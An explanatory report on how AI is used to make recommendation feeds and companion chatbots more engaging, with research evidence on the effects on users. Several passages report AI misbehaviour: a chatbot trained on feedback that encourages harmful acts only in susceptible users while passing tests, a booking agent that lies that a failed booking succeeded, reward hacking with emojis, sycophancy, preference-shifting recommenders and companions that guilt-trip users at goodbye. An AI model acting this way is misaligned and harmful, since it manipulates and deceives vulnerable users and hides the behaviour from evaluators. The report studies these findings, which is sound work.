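The newest recommenders also reason in text before they recommend. Kuaishou ran one for ten days in part of its local-services section, which sells things like restaurant deals. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) estimates that the recommender would add hundreds of millions of yuan a year in revenue. People can buy more without staying longer, so this estimate doesn't show that the recommender holds attention for longer.

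### Planning over many sessions

The usual ranking formula scores a post by how the user is likely to react to it. With reinforcement learning, a system can instead learn which choices lead to the largest total reward over time:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward now, r₂ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0, the system optimizes only for the immediate reaction. When γ is close to 1, it will trade a worse reaction today for better ones later.

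Optimizing for long-term engagement can be good for users. A platform might show someone an unfamiliar topic that they come to love, or hold back clickbait that would drive them away by the end of the month. But a recommender system could also keep people engaged for longer by changing what they like.

Suppose a user watches for 10 minutes per visit when the feed shows a varied mix of documentaries. If the feed pushes outrage clips instead, the user watches for only 8 minutes on each of the first three visits, but then develops a taste for the clips and watches for 14 minutes per visit. The documentaries get more watch time over three visits (30 minutes against 24), but the outrage clips get more over ten (122 minutes against 100, leaving out γ for simplicity). A system trained to maximise watch time over ten visits would learn to push outrage, even if the user would have preferred to go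 on enjoying documentaries.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training over long horizons creates a direct incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Nobody at the company has to intend this. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of an online shop whose recommender learns to change customers' tastes in ways that raise sales but harm the customers.

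Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this kind of behaviour "user tampering". In their simulation of a news recommender, a standard learning algorithm learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations so that it could serve them polarised content more reliably afterwards. The researchers wrote the rules by which those users changed, so the result shows that an algorithm can find such a strategy if it exists, but not how easily real people's tastes change.

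Slow changes in taste and noisy data are also a practical obstacle. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* suggests that they may keep a system that looks only a short way ahead from ever detecting its own influence. YouTube uses reinforcement learning to rank the videos on its watch page, according to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, a Google paper (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The model estimates the long-term value of a ranking, but its rewards are based on what people do within a session. The paper is evidence that a large platform uses the technique, but not that the technique has changed anyone's tastes.

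An ordinary A/B test could not show whether a system serves existing tastes better or creates tastes that are easier to serve, because watch time rises in both cases. A better test would run two ranking systems on separate groups of users for several months, then show both groups the same neutral selection of videos and compare what they chose. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Evans and Kasirzadeh had results from such a test.

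Carroll and colleagues want designers to estimate these shifts before launch, using a model of users trained on past behaviour, and to penalise the harmful ones. They suggest treating a shift as safe if it is close to how people's tastes would have changed without the system. That baseline is hard to observe on a platform where the system has chosen nearly everything people have seen.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to preventing all changes to users' preferences, because people often consent to these changes. Someone who asks for an introduction to jazz, for example, wants their taste to change. The paper proposes that recommenders learn meta-preferences, which are what people want their preferences to be. This is difficult for platforms because watch time contains little information about meta-preferences.

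### Feeds that make their own videos

A recommender can choose only among items that exist, however good its predictions are. Generative AI removes that limit, because the system could make a video for a particular person when nothing in the library quite suits them.

Adding more random videos would do little to hold attention longer on large platforms, which already have billions of items. Suppose the appeal of videos to one person follows a bell curve. The best of a million random videos would then be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Generating videos could help more if the platform can tailor them to viewers. It could make ten versions of a clip, measure which one holds a certain kind of viewer longest, and base the next ten on that version. Human creators already use view counts in a similar way, but they work slowly and don't tailor videos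 to a single viewer.

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and creators. This is still a plan, and AI video feeds have had mixed results so far.

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks (Perez, 2025, *Meta AI’s app downloads and daily users spiked*). Some of the new users may have come for the app's chatbot. Meta's management said that retention looked good and that usage was growing every week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*.

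By early 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app but had given no exact usage figures, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora*. Meta did say that people had generated three times as much content in its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* (2026) called the comparison a little misleading, since Vibes did not exist a year earlier. All these figures count users or videos made, so they don't show how long people watch, or whether they would watch ordinary videos for longer.

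OpenAI released its own app, Sora, on September 30, 2025, alongside the video model it announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Users could make short clips and scroll through other people's. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the app peaked at around a million daily users shortly after launch, then fell to less than half that, and that it lost roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and the app has been unavailable since April 26.

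*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes OpenAI's closure of Sora to Sora's use of computing power, although the headline suggests that worries about addiction were the reason. The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that OpenAI faced copyright problems, worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand, and wanted its limited computing power for coding and business products, where it was competing with Anthropic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had got "addicted" to TikTok while studying it for Sora, and that he deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday.

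Sora cost far more than a TikTok-like business could have earned at anything near Meta's advertising revenue per user. Sora cost a million dollars a day for 500,000 daily users, or $2 per user per day. Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, with 3.6 billion daily users across its apps, or about 18 cents per user per day.

The gap would narrow if computing became cheaper, or if more people watched videos and fewer made them, because a platform pays to generate a clip once and can then show it to millions. Sora had trouble spreading its costs this way because its fans seem to have been drawn largely by making videos. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reports that people who loved the app browsed the feed but lost surprising amounts of time to creating things. A feed that personalised every clip would have the same cost problem, since each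 video might have only one viewer.

The fall in users is better evidence about addictiveness than the cost. Many people tried a feed of AI videos and left while it was still running, though the figures don't show how long the remaining users stayed each day. The technology may return in another form. According to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI was negotiating in October 2026 to hand Sora to a start-up that would sell it to studios as a professional film-making tool rather than run another feed.

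### Faster experiments

Companies can also improve feeds by trying more changes. Wang and colleagues describe how language models at Google now do much of this work for YouTube. One agent, a language model that can use software tools, proposes changes to the ranking system's code every day, trains the altered versions and scores them on past data. A second agent chooses the most promising ones, tests them on live traffic and records the results in a journal that both agents use to make their next choices. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results.

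The agents can also rewrite the reward, the definition of success that the ranking model learns from. They search the logs for patterns, such as shared videos getting longer watch times, and use them to write a new formula. They check whether the resulting model predicts behaviour such as long watches. In one case the agents added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with the site, and the new formula beat the one engineers had written. In another they took two weeks to find settings that engineers had failed to find in several months.

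The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, while the manual process runs between one and ten. Language model fees were about $20,000 over six months. In offline tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro found better settings than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer and stronger models would probably do better.

The gain from each launch is small. Seven launches on one important part of YouTube raised the company's main metric for that part by 0.06% to 0.21%. The changes across YouTube as a whole ranged from −0.02% to +0.06%, and some were too small to distinguish from zero. The best result on another part of the site was a gain of 1.10% there, but only 0.08% across YouTube. Google doesn't name the metrics, so these figures may not be time spent. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of engineers' recent launches on the YouTube-wide metric, but the agents' larger advantage is how many ideas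 they can try.

Live testing limits how much that advantage is worth. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group of an A/B test is

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of use across people and δ is the difference the test should detect. If σ is as large as average use, detecting a change of 0.1% takes 16 × 1,000², or 16 million people, in each group. The *PROMISE* test had about 20 million. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many. Platforms can stretch their supply of users by adjusting for each person's earlier behaviour and by running several tests on the same people at once, but they can't speed up a week. Automation makes it much cheaper to invent changes than to prove that they work.

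Other companies have built similar systems. Meta (2026) says its Ranking Engineer Agent doubled the average accuracy of six advertising models over their baselines. It also says that three engineers using the agent could propose improvements to eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. This agent works only on advertisements, but Li said on the July call that agents were also helping to test changes to content ranking. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that goes from research to a finished candidate by itself, but engineers decide what enters a live test and what reaches all users.

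People still choose the goal in all of these systems. Google's instructions to its agents include guardrails, such as a limit on how far a particular metric may rise. If the goal is a form of watch time, a faster search will also be quicker to find content that leaves people wanting more, unless a guardrail rules it out.

### Chatbots inside the feed

Feeds usually infer people's preferences from their behavior, but Meta now also lets people state them. Instagram users can write instructions on a page named "Your Algo", and Facebook has a similar feature, "Shape Your Feed". Li said early results showed more than 80% retention among people who engaged with it. She did not say over what period, and people who bother to instruct a feed are probably keener users than most.

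It isn't obvious that letting people give a feed written instructions would lengthen use. Someone might ask for more woodworking and stay longer because the feed has improved, or ask for no more gambling clips and leave earlier. In the two-selves model, written instructions let the deliberating self influence the feed, which clicks and watch time do not.

Private conversations with a chatbot are another source of data. Someone planning to move house might ask a chatbot about schools in Leeds weeks before their scrolling reveals the plan. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise posts and advertisements. In its example, a chat about hiking might lead to posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to target advertisements.

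Meta will have more of this data as its assistant grows. Zuckerberg said in July that its number of daily users had risen by 60% since the company rebuilt it around a new model. Meta can't access conversations held in an incognito mode introduced this year, but people have to choose to use it.

We don't yet know whether chat data makes feeds more engaging. Li reported that several improvements to advertising models had together raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. She credited models that analyse activity across posts and advertisements, and did not mention chats. Better advertising makes each minute of scrolling worth more to the company, which gives it more reason to keep people scrolling, but doesn't keep them scrolling by itself.

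Feeds can also move into chatbots. Vibes began inside a chatbot app, and before OpenAI cancelled its work on video, Sora's team had proposed a model that would generate videos within ChatGPT.

Better prediction is the only one of these routes that live tests have clearly shown to increase the time people spend on a product, usually by well under 2% per change. Automated experiments at YouTube have produced measured gains, but Google does not name the metrics that improved. AI video feeds have reached real users, but there is no evidence that they hold people longer than ordinary feeds do. It is still conjecture that chat data will lengthen use, or that systems trained on long-term rewards are already changing people's tastes.

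## How are companion chatbots made harder to leave?

Feeds that generate their own videos are still experimental, but a chatbot already generates everything its user reads. Its developer can therefore adjust the tone of each reply, what the chatbot remembers and how it responds when a user says goodbye. Some companies train chatbots directly on whether users keep talking. Others train them on users' approval, which can also make a chatbot harder to leave, even if nobody intended that.

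### Training on the next message

Chai is an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its developer, Chai Research, described in 2023 how it had trained a reward model on its users' behaviour. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, reasoned that people who find a reply engaging tend to keep writing. The chat logs therefore already contain the feedback, and the company doesn't have to pay anyone to rate replies. The most successful version worked like this:

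1. Engineers trained GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had led to bland replies.
2. Software labelled old replies as good if the user had gone on to send at least two more messages and had not asked the chatbot to try again.
3. A small reward model learned from millions of these labels to predict whether a new reply would be good in this sense.
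4. In each live conversation, the language model wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Chai Research ran a thirty-day A/B test on new users, comparing the plain language model with three reward models, each trained to predict something different.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
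| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another try | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Perhaps a reply can prompt users to answer without giving them a reason to return the next day. The retention figures are relative, so if 10 of every 100 users would otherwise have returned on day 30, a 30% gain means 13 do.

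Irvine and colleagues report that conversations grew by up to 70% across all their tests. A gain that large can come from a small change in each reply. If the chance that the user sends another message is always 0.90, the expected conversation is 10 messages long, by the same formula as for a feed. If better replies raise the chance to 0.94, the expected length grows to about 17 messages. The chance of stopping after any one reply falls from 10% to 6%, a 40% reduction. The 16.8% gain in the table would require a rise from 0.90 to only about 0.914.

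The method also worked better with more data and computing. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and a reward model ten times as large added about 5. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but took four times as much computing. As computing gets cheaper, a company can therefore lengthen conversations without developing a new method. Chai Research started choosing among eight candidates in December 2023, once it had more chips.

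Training on users' ratings worked less well. Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings contained little information about which replies were better.

Chai Research's own timeline lists further gains with models much stronger than GPT-J, which was weak even in 2023 and therefore easier to improve. In May 2023 the company began using reinforcement learning to train the language model itself to make chat sessions less likely to end. It credits later training methods with raising engagement by 20% in March 2024 and 15% in March 2025. In December 2025 it introduced much larger models, and it says that screen time and revenue both rose by 25%. In *CHAI Secures Investment*,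 the company says its average session lengthened from 60 to 90 minutes while its daily users increased from 800,000 to 2 million. These are the company's own claims, and the average session could have lengthened for many reasons besides the training.

Meta has published better evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company tuned the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model on their choices, used it to improve the language model, released the result, and collected new conversations for the next round. The company produced fifteen versions this way, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

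In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight versions increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Individual changes to feeds have usually added well under 2% to time spent, though the metrics differ and Meta does not say exactly what it counted. Gains this large may not last, because AI characters are a young product with more obvious faults to fix.

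Some of the gains probably came from fixing those faults, which made the product better. During the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%.

Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in the live test, engagement was 2.9% lower among people who used the characters. The language model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and its replies had filled up with emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning sign. A reward model's errors therefore limit how far a company can increase a chatbot's engagement through this training, though a better reward model would raise that limit.

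### Training on approval

A developer can also train a chatbot to please people without measuring how long they stay. The main risk is sycophancy, where the chatbot tends to agree with and flatter its user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, and it believes that this change and others together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

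As a made-up example, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and sell homemade candles. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.7. If predicted approval counts for 20% of the total score, the frank reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55.

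Nie and colleagues at Meta found two reasons why thumbs-up ratings favour the wrong replies. People often give them at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict the ratings learns to score flattery highly. People also tend not to rate clarifying questions, even useful ones, so the model learns to give long answers higher scores. The team concluded that the model's predictions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help select training examples.

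OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement afterwards, which said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

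OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update is good evidence that training on user approval can produce sycophancy, but weaker evidence that sycophancy keeps people using a chatbot for longer. OpenAI published no figures on whether the update made people use ChatGPT more, and the update was fully available for only a few days.

The response to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o also suggests how hard a chatbot can be to leave. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI says some of these subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune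 (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people.

Some users described losing GPT-4o as they might describe losing a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions to the model's first withdrawal, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". But many others were angry for practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of them. Other posts complained about disrupted work or losing the right to choose. Of the roughly 57,000 posts studied in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, including companionship and practical help, and about 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance.

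People who post in a campaign are likely to be the most upset, so these percentages don't apply to all users of the model. The April update also can't explain most of the attachment, because OpenAI had rolled it back months before the first withdrawal. OpenAI says the protesters' feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Attached users can push a company towards a warmer chatbot even if it never trains on engagement.

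### Treating susceptible users differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce a chatbot that behaves well with most people and badly with the few who reward bad behavior. Such a chatbot would be harder to catch than one that flatters everyone, which is fairly easy to notice.

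One study used simulated users instead of people. In one setting, a language model played a user who told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and then rated the chatbot's reply as positive or negative. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The chatbot started as a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to be safe. But when every simulated user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful acts.

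The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and gave good advice high ratings. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this without being told to look for vulnerable people, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings from both.

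Such a chatbot could easily pass a test that measures only averages. If it gives bad advice only to susceptible users, at most 20 of every 1,000 ordinary users will see any, and a tester who never mentions being lonely or dependent may see none. The version trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved its test scores but did little to change its behaviour.

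Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter the data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip.

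The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in commercial products. The models were small by current standards, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

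Real data could strengthen the effect in another way. Someone who sends 200 messages a day produces 20 times as much feedback as someone who sends 10, so training on users' conversations will mostly reflect the heaviest users unless a developer corrects for this. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 chatbot users over time, found that those who used chatbots more intensively at the start were also more engaged later, so the same people may keep supplying much of the data.

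### What happens at a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, so the app can detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 11% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers tested six popular apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish) to see how they respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers checked whether the reply used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to delay the exit.

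When users said goodbye, five companion apps tried to keep them from leaving an average of 37% of the time. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer and, in role-play, physically refusing to let the user go.

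The companies may not have designed this behaviour. Language models could have learned it from fiction about clingy lovers, and on several of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters whose personalities may have prompted it. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its developer openly trains for longer conversations, so training for engagement doesn't necessarily produce clingy replies to goodbyes. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid them.

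The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

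| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

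Every tactic kept people chatting longer than an ordinary farewell did. The pushy tactics made some people angry, and anger explained part of the increase in messages but not the extra time they spent, probably because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Many others stayed out of politeness, including one participant who reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

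The hint worked best and did not significantly raise people's intention to quit. This is bad for users because a company that tested all five replies would have good commercial reasons to keep the hint. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made participants much more curious but no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. The result resembles the gap between wanting something and liking it, though curiosity about an unfinished sentence is very different from craving a drug.

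The effect on total use may still be small. The hint added about 80 seconds to a single conversation, and users spent much of that asking about the hint and reading the answer. Nobody tested whether it would work as well on people who had seen it many times. The stated intentions to quit came from people imagining an app they had never used, so they're weak evidence of whether attached users would leave.

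### Memory, voice and other features

Memory also makes chatbots harder to leave. An app with memory saves facts from earlier chats, such as the name of the user's sister, and adds them to the language model's input before it replies. This makes the replies more useful and personal, but a user who switches to a rival would have to explain their life again.

Memory may strengthen sycophancy too, since a chatbot that has stored someone's opinions can agree with more of them. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory did so generally. Williams and colleagues suggest that memory could also help a chatbot learn to behave badly with only one kind of user, because it provides details that identify those users.

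Voice could make a companion feel more like a person, and it lets people talk while they cook or drive. But voice conversations depend on quick replies. When Chai Research added a one-second delay to its text replies, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A pause is probably more awkward in speech than in text, so faster models may help voice companions the most.

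Some companions also send pictures or messages that the user didn't ask for. Meta first let its characters make pictures on request, which increased how regularly people used them by 1.7%. It then let the characters send pictures unprompted, and that version added a further 2.1%, though it also included other improvements. These pictures arrive during a conversation, whereas a message that arrives when the app is closed, such as a question about how a job interview went, gives the user a cue to open it. If such a message works, it should raise retention more than it lengthens each chat.

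An affection score is a number that goes up as the user talks to a character. It may unlock new outfits, scenes or kinds of conversation. A user who stops talking misses the next reward and perhaps loses progress, as in many video games. The score may also make it seem that the character's feelings depend on how often the user visits. Someone could enjoy this as a game without being deceived, so the score's effect probably depends on whether the user takes the character's affection seriously.

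### Relationships without a natural end

A relationship with an AI companion has no natural end point, just as a feed has no last post. Knox and colleagues argue that this could be harmful in itself. People drift apart, move away or die, but an AI companion can stay available indefinitely and be just as attentive after a year of silence. A user who has bonded with it may come to feel responsible for it and keep visiting out of duty.

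One Replika user realised that the chatbot's existence depended on their account and worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer log in. The thought was so upsetting that they stopped talking to it for about a day. Others have reported companions that say they are hurt by being abandoned or afraid of it. A chatbot that pleads when a user says goodbye could plausibly reinforce the belief that leaving would harm it.

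Knox and colleagues connect such harmful traits to causes such as training for engagement, commercial incentives and designs that encourage users to believe a character has feelings. Another possible cause is designing for what users want now instead of what they want on reflection, like handing a cigarette to a friend who is trying to quit. The possible harms include less control over one's own life, worse relationships with other people, and lost time and money. Knox and colleagues present all of these links as hypotheses for others to test, and the evidence for this one comes mainly from users' stories and fiction.

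A companion chatbot's lack of a planned end may not be a flaw. Good friendships don't have one either, and few people think they would be better if they did. Companions also do end in practice, sometimes abruptly, as GPT-4o's users discovered. Knox and colleagues list this as a separate danger, so users might struggle to leave a companion that its maker can too easily remove.

Giving a companion an ending might also hurt people. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset many children. But some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy ending like this could make it easier for a user to stop or cut down. A company could test the idea by giving some users a companion whose story ends, then comparing how many users in each group managed to cut down when they wanted to.

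### What companies promise and what tests can check

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that it cares more about whether people get done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. After the GPT-4o update, it had already promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back models over problems with their behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. But its A/B tests also track how much people use a new model, so staff choosing what to launch can still see which version keeps people longer.

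Meta and Chai Research make no such promise about their companions. Nie and colleagues say their goal is to increase engagement, and Chai Research describes its latest training as an effort to raise revenue and screen time.

Outsiders can check some of this behaviour without access to a company's data. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues released in 2025, tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour with 660 prompts, including attempts to keep users by posing as a friend. INTIMA, which researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published the same year, uses 368 prompts to compare how often a model encourages companionship with how often it sets boundaries.

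Short prompts from an anonymous tester can show what a chatbot does by default, as the goodbye audit did. They are less likely to show what it does after months of conversation, or with someone it has learned to treat differently. To test for this, researchers could build long chat histories for many simulated users, some contented and some lonely, have each say goodbye in the same words, and compare the replies.

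## What does companion use do to people?

Companies can use A/B tests to learn whether a change to a chatbot keeps people talking, but the results reveal little about whether those people end up happier, lonelier or unable to stop. Researchers have studied these questions in two main ways. Some randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or do something else. These experiments can show the chatbot's effects, but they usually last only a few weeks. Others study people who already use companions, sometimes for years. Those people may have already differed from other people before they started. For example, lonely people may seek out companions, so a link between companion use and loneliness doesn't show which came first.

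### Short-term relief from loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 people online and assigned each one of five ways to spend 15 minutes. Some talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Others talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person, talked to a real stranger, watched YouTube, or did nothing.

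| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Real stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as a stranger did. The drop after YouTube was not statistically significant, but the drop after the chatbot was less than four points larger, and both groups were small. The researchers also excluded about half the participants for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they ignored that question.

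People who talked to the chatbot felt less lonely afterwards than they had predicted. In a later experiment, the relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard, and less from how well the chatbot handled the conversation.

In another experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises the result: people felt relief each day, but it did not build up from one session to the next. Painkillers also give temporary relief, and someone who depends on them may have good reason to keep taking them.

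Longer trials have had mixed results. In a 2026 trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, which De Freitas describes, people who texted a randomly chosen human peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a supportive chatbot. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Cachia and colleagues (2026), including De Freitas, tested a chatbot companion designed for wellness in a six-week trial with college students, published in *NEJM AI*. Students who received the companion reported better wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students who did not. The comparison group got no substitute activity, so some of the gain may have come from students expecting the app to help.

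*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or, as a substitute, play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

Some participants, especially those who saw Replika as humanlike, thought it had affected their relationships. People with a stronger desire for company were more likely to see it as humanlike. But the main measure of this effect counted both help and harm, so it doesn't show that Replika damaged anyone's relationships.

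Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. This is evidence against the idea that any companion chatbot will hook whoever tries it. It is weaker evidence about rare cases, because if 2% of users lost control of their use, a group of about 90 people would contain only one or two of them. The participants were also paid volunteers who hadn't sought a companion.

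### A month with ChatGPT

The best-known trial is a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups.

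On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused these changes or whether something else did, such as holidays or the time of year.

The trial can compare versions of the chatbot with each other. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text. But the voices changed how long people used the chatbot, so adjusting for time can reintroduce the differences between people that random assignment removes.

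Talking about personal matters made people slightly lonelier than choosing their own topics did, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot longer, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that people might rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving. If so, looking only for signs of romance or friendship would miss some reliance.

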